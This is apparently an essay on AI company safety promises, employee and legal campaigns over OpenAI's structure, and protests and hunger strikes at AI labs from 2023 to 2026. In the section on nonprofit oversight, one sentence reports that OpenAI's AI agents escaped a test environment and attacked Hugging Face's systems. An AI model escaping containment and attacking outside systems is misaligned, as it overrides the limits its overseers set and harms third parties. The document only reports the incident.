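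The pause letter's signatories had asked for something "public and verifiable". The White House promises were public but not verifiable. A verifiable promise to protect model weights would name a security standard, a deadline and an outside body to confirm the result.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework with a third version, which no longer contained the promise to pause. In September 2023 the company had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind.

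Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group keeps its existing level 3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights, moved to the second group. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally," the company wrote. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. In the second, which is close to a conditional pause, all its competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic can't.

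Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also found that its thresholds were unclear in practice. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but slower laboratory studies did not show that they were dangerous. Meanwhile, Washington had turned from regulation towards competitiveness. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

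Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old rules gave staff a bad incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would have triggered very burdensome measures or a pause. He says the matter had become urgent because Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he believed the company could not meet the matching security requirements in that time without stopping development, perhaps for years. Keeping the promise had required almost no sacrifice in 2023, and Anthropic withdrew it as it became clear how much keeping it would require. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that February is unlikely to have caused the change, since Karnofsky had been pressing for it for about a year.

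Not all the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and the company should never have published it, but he also wrote that "if you break promises you should be held accountable". He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks the company for admitting the change before it broke the rule in practice. But he argues that people relied on the promise and that future promises, from Anthropic or anyone else, will now be harder to believe.

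Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revision, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Williams and Freund trace the policy's exceptions through its versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. People had good grounds to read the first version as a firm promise, but from October 2024 Anthropic had disclosed the broader exception, though not prominently.

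Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the change but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They value the new public list of safety goals and the new reports, due every three to six months, on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades itself on them, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. They also worry that rivals will weaken their own frameworks and use Anthropic as an excuse.

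In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the policy always focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that current AI can do, such as through ordinary chatbot errors. She also argues that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

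Publishing a safety framework has proved more durable than the promise to pause. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish one, so a company can no longer stop publishing its framework as easily as Anthropic changed the contents of its own. Companies still decide for themselves whether to pause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). In November, four months after employees of several AI companies signed a letter on pacing development, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

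## Staff and outside campaigns to change OpenAI's rules and structure, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. OpenAI had given a nonprofit board that kind of power over its business. Between 2023 and 2025, current and former employees and outside groups fought over who should hold that power and who could criticise the company in public.

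### The staff letter for Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated purpose is to make sure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that work largely on their own and do most paid work better than people. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors owed their duty to the mission, so they could act against investors' interests if the mission required it.

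On Friday 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, accusing him of failing to be "consistently candid in his communications", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned that evening. On Sunday the board hired a second interim chief executive. Microsoft had already invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Just before midnight that day its head, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, Fortune (2023) reported.

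Employees then wrote to the board, calling on every director to resign and on the board to appoint new independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, they might join the new Microsoft subsidiary, which had promised a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted one. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that 747 of the 770 employees had signed by the end of Monday. Late on Tuesday OpenAI said it had reached a deal for Altman to return, and it later confirmed a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. D'Angelo had been one of the directors who dismissed Altman, so the staff won Altman's reinstatement and most of the change to the board they had demanded.

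The threat worked mainly because nearly everyone joined it. About 4,000 people signed the Maven petition at Google, but Google could have carried on without them. At OpenAI, 97 per cent of the staff signed, and if they had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost nobody to run it. Such threats are usually weakened by each person's fear of being the only one to leave, but Microsoft's offer also gave employees somewhere to go together.

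The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. Business Insider later spoke to employees who had not wanted to work at Microsoft. One former employee called the letter "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Wccftech adds that Microsoft had made its offer only verbally and that some employees felt pressured to sign the letter.

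The directors could not safely assume the employees were bluffing, because the company would collapse if the directors guessed wrong. They had apparently considered that outcome, since the employees' letter claimed that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A board that believes this is hard to sway by threatening the company's survival, and three directors held out through Monday. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had helped to remove Altman, but by then he had signed the staff letter and said he deeply regretted his part.

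Investors wanted the same result as the staff, and some were considering a lawsuit, but their legal position was weak. They had no vote on the nonprofit's board and, like employees, had signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a mass departure could have made the directors' control worthless, so the staff letter, backed by Microsoft's offer, probably decided the outcome.

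This is the clearest case of employees' leverage at any frontier AI company, but it is little evidence of whether staff could force a company to be more cautious. The signatories included senior executives, investors supported them, and they had a financial interest in the outcome through their own shares. Employees who asked the company to slow a release or drop a contract would have most of these factors against them.

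### Exit agreements

Six months later, former employees showed that OpenAI had used the same shares to deter criticism. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or disclose that the promise existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

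The report came days after the resignations of Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI. The day after the report, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers and said it would not cancel vested equity.

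Publicity almost certainly caused this operational change. The change addressed the complaint directly and came within a week, and no new law or competitor's move explains it. OpenAI also had little to lose by giving up the power, since it said it had never used it. Refusing could have hurt retention and hiring, because every current employee with equity would one day be a former employee and rivals were trying to hire the same people.

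Anthropic had used similar promises, though without tying them to equity. In June 2024 Oliver Habryka, the critic of its scaling policy, wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had asked some departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or disclose that they had signed. In early July Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed that the company had routinely put such terms in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, and accepted that this conflicted with its mission. He wrote that Anthropic had begun removing the terms on 1 June and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. If that date is right, Anthropic started about a week after OpenAI gave way and before anyone had publicly accused it, so it may have been responding to the pressure on OpenAI.

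### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind and one had previously worked there. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than governments do and have little obligation to share what they know, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories involved no illegal conduct. They asked every advanced AI company to accept four principles. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous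 hotline for staff concerns, and in October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns. Its record on each principle was as follows.

1. The company will not use contracts to prevent criticism about risks, or punish critics through pay they have already earned. OpenAI had mostly done this twelve days before the letter. It kept the agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.
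2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. OpenAI partly met this. Staff could report anonymously through the hotline, but OpenAI named no independent organisation to receive their reports.
3. The company will support open criticism, and let staff raise risks with the public as long as they protect trade secrets. OpenAI again went part of the way. Its policy confirmed that employees could go to government agencies, but it did not give them a general right to go to the public.
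4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI made no such promise.

The fourth principle asked the most of companies. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a signatory, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from confidential information, which is anything the company has not published, including internal discussions and details of safety measures with no commercial value. The signatories were willing to protect trade secrets, but OpenAI's confidentiality rules covered both, so an employee who wanted to describe a failed safety test would probably have to break them.

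The letter had little effect on OpenAI. The company made its most complete concession before the letter, and the October policy probably had other causes. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities, and senators wrote to Altman with similar questions. The October policy confirms the right to approach government agencies, which addresses those complaints more directly than it addresses the letter.

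California later wrote some of the signatories' requests into law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company, and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. It does not protect employees who go to the press.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

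The board's attempt to remove Altman had made investors uneasy about a structure in which a nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive without consulting them. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic and xAI had. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

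On 17 April 2025 a group of legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees wrote to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. More than 30 people signed, including nine former employees, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. The signatories asked the attorneys general to demand an explanation of how OpenAI's restructuring plan served its charitable purpose, and to stop the plan and keep the nonprofit in control.

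Not For Private Gain (2025) based its case on OpenAI's own statements. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that the company's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and he had listed the safeguards: the nonprofit had control, its directors had to put the mission first, a majority of them held no equity, investors' profits were capped, and AGI would belong to the nonprofit. The signatories asked why these protections had become obstacles a year later.

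They also argued that the plan would take power from the attorneys general. State law let both officials enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the public. Once a public benefit corporation ran the business, only its shareholders could sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose, and shareholders would have a financial reason to want it neglected.

### From the May announcement to the October agreements

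On 5 May, less than three weeks after the date of the letter, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, and the cap on profits would end.

The campaigners were encouraged but not satisfied. In a second letter on 12 May, Not For Private Gain pointed out that "control" could mean very little. A shareholder with most of the votes can elect directors but cannot tell them what to do. Directors chosen by the nonprofit, and any replacements, would still have a legal duty to balance the mission against profit. The group therefore asked for a clause in the new company's founding document putting the mission above everything else, and for the nonprofit to have the power to dismiss directors and executives.

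Negotiations with the attorneys general lasted until late October. Both then agreed not to object to the restructuring, in return for 20 conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the plan of December 2024 and the result:

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only for decisions on safety and security |
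| Nonprofit control | Full management | None | Approval over safety and security; appoints directors and can remove them |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the 20 conditions |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to help a safer rival that is close to AGI | Yes | No by default | Yes, through OpenAI's Charter |
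| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

The most important gain is that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a new model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide such questions. These terms are also easier to enforce than the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice before it weakens the nonprofit's rights and to make senior managers available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

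OpenAI kept the changes that mattered most to its investors. It removed the cap on profits and the rule that AGI would belong to the nonprofit, and it opened the way to selling shares to the public. The campaigners had called these changes potentially extraordinary transfers of wealth and power from the public to investors.

### The letter or the law

OpenAI's announcement in May attributed the decision to "hearing from civic leaders" and to talks with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) mentions only "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI had reason to say it had listened rather than yielded to a prosecutor, and Jennings, as an elected official, had reason to claim credit for the result.

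Both attorneys general began investigating before the April 2025 letter. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan reached her. Bonta, in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), described an investigation of about a year and a half, which would put its start in spring 2024. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, claims that campaigners brought about the state's intervention. The letter came too late to have started it, but earlier complaints might have, such as Public Citizen's January 2024 request that Bonta look into OpenAI's nonprofit status.

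The attorneys general could also block the deal, which the campaigners could not do. OpenAI needed them not to object, because a lawsuit from either could have delayed the restructuring and the investment that depended on it. Hoechst had similarly depended on the state of Hesse for permits. When 44 attorneys general asked Facebook to abandon Instagram for children in 2021, the company needed nothing from them and kept building it.

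OpenAI's response to a separate petition soon after its reversal supports this reading. Ten days after thanking civic leaders, the company was still defending the restructuring to Bonta, who could stop the deal, against objections from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) praised the work of "civic leaders" but accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

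The law forced OpenAI to negotiate, but campaigners probably made the terms somewhat stricter. They had asked for a duty to put the mission above all else and got one for safety and security. They had also asked for the nonprofit to have the power to dismiss directors and executives, and it got that power over directors. Jennings says she aimed for nonprofit control and the priority of safety from the start, so she might have won much of this without the campaigners. But their letters gave her and Bonta a detailed legal argument and made it likely that someone would notice a weak settlement.

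Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, was also suing over its move away from the nonprofit model. The lawsuit added to the uncertainty around the deal but did not stop it. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the claims.

### Whether nonprofit control has meant anything

The conditions remain in place after their first year, but critics doubt that they restrain the company much. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and so were expected to supervise themselves.

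The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by opponents of the restructuring, concludes that the company met the minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. But Christiano's appointment is more than a formality, because his expertise matches the committee's task.

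The safety committee's resources are a more serious gap. Not For Private Gain had warned that part-time directors could not oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own. OpenAI must supply whatever staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, but the California agreement does not oblige the nonprofit to ask for them. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California attorney general's office announced an investigation in September, so the official who negotiated the conditions now has a reason to examine how OpenAI manages such risks.

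### Subpoenas to the critics

While negotiating with the attorneys general, OpenAI also took legal steps against some of its critics. On 19 August 2025, a man came to Tyler Johnston's home with a subpoena, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and had published a long critical history of OpenAI. The subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, was part of OpenAI's case against Musk. NBC News later counted at least seven nonprofits that had received one.

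Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, gave the fullest account. He had signed both of Not For Private Gain's letters in 2025 and had worked on SB 53. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin recalled that a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted, among other things, all his private communications about SB 53. He kept quiet until Newsom had signed the bill, to avoid distracting from it.

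Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena, and suggested that making a group uninsurable could silence it as effectively as intimidation could. He denied being an ally of Musk and pointed out that he had criticised xAI more harshly than OpenAI. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told NBC News that her organisation's subpoena followed its leading role in the petition to Bonta.

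Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors had funded or coordinated its critics. He added that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only commented on how to fit it with other rules.

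Part of this defence is reasonable. Musk owned a direct competitor and was trying to stop the restructuring in court, and Encode had filed a brief supporting that effort, so OpenAI could fairly ask who funded the groups on the other side. But OpenAI asked for much more than funding records. Calvin's messages about a state bill and Johnston's correspondence with journalists and lawmakers had little to do with whether Musk had a valid claim. Small nonprofits also bear the cost of answering a subpoena whether or not it turns up anything. On the scale of responses, these subpoenas are a counter-action, even if OpenAI also had a genuine legal purpose.

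Some OpenAI staff objected. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. The subpoenas did not stop the campaign. Encode and the Midas Project reached a wider audience with their criticism once they spoke about the subpoenas, and Calvin signed the group's assessment of the October agreements. The subpoenas did damage OpenAI's standing with charities that its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, might fund. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the subpoenas and the overlapping boards have unsettled the leaders of other nonprofits. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

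## Protests and hunger strikes outside the labs, 2025 to July 2026

The campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring could appeal to two attorneys general with the power to block it. The people who demonstrated outside AI companies in 2025 and 2026 had no such official on their side, and most didn't work at the companies, so they couldn't withhold their labor. They relied on press coverage and on reminding executives of their own past promises and admissions.

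### Google's missing safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying it led rival models by "meaningful margins", and within days offered it free to all its users. Google did not publish a model card, a document that describes how a company tested a model and what dangers it found.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three sets of promises that Google appeared to have broken. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would publish safety results, and it agreed to a similar G7 code of conduct. In Seoul in May 2024 it promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain whether and how governments and other outsiders took part.

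PauseAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to developing the most powerful AI, based a campaign on the Seoul promises. Most of the dates up to June come from PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, and Google's replies come from press reports.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", with no safety information |
| 2 April | Google tells reporters that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
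| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says a model card will follow when the experimental stage ends |
| 9 April | Reporters note that Google has not said whether British or American government testers examined the model |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card that does not mention outside testers |
| 17 April | Google calls any suggestion that it broke its promises "inaccurate" |
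| 28 April | Google adds 17 pages on specific tests and mentions external testers without naming them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 30 June | PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind's London office |
| 29 August | Sixty UK parliamentarians accuse Google DeepMind of a breach of trust; Google says it is keeping its promises and names four testers |
| November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and names outside testers |

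Google made both of its April disclosures after reporters had asked about the missing card and two months before the protest. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the first card "meager". He suspected that Google had released the model before it finished testing, but said it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the full launch. PauseAI says in *The Google DeepMind Protest* that Google published the card "under pressure", which is fair, but the known pressure in April came from journalists and policy experts.

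The protesters set aside PauseAI's larger aim of a moratorium and asked Google for three things:

1. to count a model as deployed once the public can use it;
2. to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
3. to name, for each release, the government agencies and independent groups that tested the model, and to say when they did so.

The organisers had expected more than 100 people and called the event their biggest so far. Volunteers then emailed their representatives and asked them to sign PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which made the same demands. The 60 original signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne, the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The letter now lists 63 signatories.

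In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company stood by its testing and reporting. Google had not answered earlier press questions about the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The company then told TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to AISI and to three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It said AISI received the model only after the public release, which confirmed part of the complaint.

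Google had a defence, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for companies to report on their models' abilities and risks, and companies need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google's handling of the promise to explain the role of governments is harder to defend, because reporters asked about this in April and the company did not answer until late August.

Some people who work on AI safety also thought PauseAI had picked the wrong company, since Meta and xAI disclosed less. xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, its July model, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its research tool Deep Research. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind's London headquarters was close by. The choice also made tactical sense, because Google DeepMind had a better reputation for safety than Meta or xAI, and King found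 that boycotts of admired companies draw more coverage.

### What Google did with its next model

Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview" in November 2025 and published its model card at the same time. In the spring, it had used the "experimental" label to justify publishing nothing about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google never announced that it had accepted PauseAI's definition of deployment, but in this case it acted as though it had.

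Pichai's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, also reports that Google gave AISI early access and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarises some of the outside results. For chemical and biological weapons, the testers found that the model could save trained people time but gave less skilled users little help, and sometimes hindered them. For radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse as "moderate" on a four-step scale from minimal to catastrophic. The report does not say which group produced each of these results. The testers used a similar earlier version of the model, and Google found no material change in ability between that version and the final one.

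This was an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared companies' disclosures as of November 2025. OpenAI had listed nine groups that tested GPT-5, including AISI and its American counterpart, while Google had named none in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google gave outsiders the fullest access to a version of that model dated 6 May, six weeks after the model became available to the public.

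PauseAI deserves some credit for the change. The August letter and TIME's questions about it probably led Google to name the testers after months of withholding their names despite criticism. The case for crediting PauseAI with Google's handling of Gemini 3 is weaker, because Google had other reasons to do better. The European Union's code of practice for AI, which Google signed in the summer of 2025, requires companies to have qualified outsiders test their most capable models in most cases. Google had also given AISI earlier Gemini models, so the spring release may have been a lapse that it meant to correct anyway. In December it widened its work with AISI to include joint research (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). Neither that agreement nor the launch post set a timetable for future safety reports or gave the dates of the outside tests.

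### Blockades at OpenAI

Stop AI, a group based in the San Francisco Bay Area, demands that the US government shut down OpenAI and every other company building AGI, and permanently ban AGI development, according to the group's self-description reproduced in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. Members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police arrested several of them, including in February 2025.

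The group welcomed the prospect of a trial because it wanted a jury to consider whether AI threatens humanity with extinction. In November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco public defender's office interrupted a public talk by Sam Altman and handed him a subpoena as a potential witness in the criminal case.

Later that month OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat of violence from a man previously associated with Stop AI. The company advised them to take off their badges when they left and to avoid wearing clothes with its logo. Stop AI said that it was committed to nonviolence and that the man was no longer a member.

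The blockades won no concession, and Luders's model explains why. Blocking a door delays some employees for part of a day, but OpenAI would lose everything by closing. Stop AI was also directing its demand at the government, so OpenAI could not have met it even if it had wanted to talk. The alleged threat, though the group disowned it, gave the company a reason to treat protesters as a security problem.

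### The hunger strikes

Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, stopped eating after a meal on 31 August 2025 and set up a chair outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters the next day. He consumed only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He had gone without food for 14 days in 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to end the global AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day of his hunger strike, Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting.

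Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi's request was narrower than Reichstadter's main demand, which Anthropic could not have met without giving up its business. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

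Neither man got an answer. Anthropic had made no public response after two weeks, and Google DeepMind gave reporters a general statement about the importance of safety that did not address the request. Trazzi fainted, two doctors advised him to eat, and he stopped after about a week. Reichstadter continued for 30 days, according to Futurism.

Some people who shared the strikers' fears disliked the method. They argued that a hunger strike makes its target look like a villain for letting someone suffer, and that Hassabis and Amodei had been among the executives most open about the danger. The strikers' defenders replied that any protest accuses someone of doing wrong, and that such an accusation is unavoidable when the alleged wrong is risking human extinction. Some added that the chief executives' silence was useful because it made them look indifferent.

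Critics also objected to the demand, arguing that DeepMind's promise would never take effect because the other companies would almost certainly never stop unless governments made them. They thought Trazzi should have asked Hassabis to lobby the American government to stop every company, perhaps on condition that China did the same. One sceptic of hunger strikes nonetheless called Trazzi's demand clever, because DeepMind would give up almost nothing by accepting it and the campaign would gain a great deal of publicity if it did.

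### Hassabis's answer at Davos

Hassabis gave his answer four months later, to Emily Chang of Bloomberg rather than to the strikers. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, she asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing, to give regulation and society time to adjust. "I think so," he replied. He said he had long hoped that the best scientists would take the final steps towards AGI together, in an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

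Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January 2026. Two newsletters written that week support this date. The journalist Robert Wright's newsletter of 23 January, excerpted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), places the answer "at Davos this week", as does Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

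Stop The AI Race, a group Trazzi helps organise, treated the answer as a victory. On its page for a march in March, the group recalled the September request, noted that Hassabis was now open to the idea and concluded, "Public pressure works" (Stop The AI Race, 2026).

There is little evidence for that. Hassabis's answer came after the demand and resembles it, but he was responding to a journalist's hypothetical question. He also gave a personal view, while Trazzi had asked for a statement of what DeepMind would do. He had held much the same position for years. He refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought a pause was useless unless the whole world joined, including China. He also argued that a pause could make matters worse, because chips would keep improving and many more developers could build dangerous systems once it ended. He did not repeat that objection in his reply to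 Chang, so his view may have softened. The strikes may also have made the question more familiar to interviewers, but neither Hassabis nor Chang has credited them.

### What a conditional promise is worth

Wright thought that safety advocates had applauded too quickly. He wrote that Hassabis's statement was "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon. Hassabis made a similar point, adding that a pause was "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

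At another Davos session that week, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, and Amodei agreed that it would be "better for the world". But Amodei saw no easy way to enforce an agreement that would bind rivals as well as Anthropic. Transformer described the executives as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has reason not to do so alone.

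The campaign had also made the promise easier to give by adding more companies to its condition, which made it less likely that anyone would ever have to keep it. Trazzi's original condition covered the other major AI companies. By 2026 Stop The AI Race was asking chief executives to stop if every other laboratory in the world, including those in China, credibly did so, with independent auditors checking.

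If seven companies each promise to stop once the other six have stopped, all seven can still carry on without breaking their word, because the others have not stopped. To pause together, they would also need a common date, as the six Nashville stores had when they desegregated together, and a way to check on one another. Stop The AI Race called for auditors but set no date. Trazzi nevertheless told Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, that once everyone had agreed, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI".

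The promise does seem to carry some risk for the chief executive who makes it, though. If it carried none, Altman, Musk and Amodei would have had little reason to hold back, yet campaigners were still asking them for it in March. A public promise to stop under stated conditions could become awkward if a government offered to bring those conditions about. It also takes away the excuse that no rival would agree, and it gives campaigners something to quote, as the 2023 statement on extinction did.

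### The marches of 2026

Within weeks of Hassabis's answer, on 28 February 2026, more than 300 people, by the organisers' count, marched in London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. The marchers noted that Hassabis had supported a pause in principle, and they asked the other chief executives to do the same as a first step towards binding international rules.

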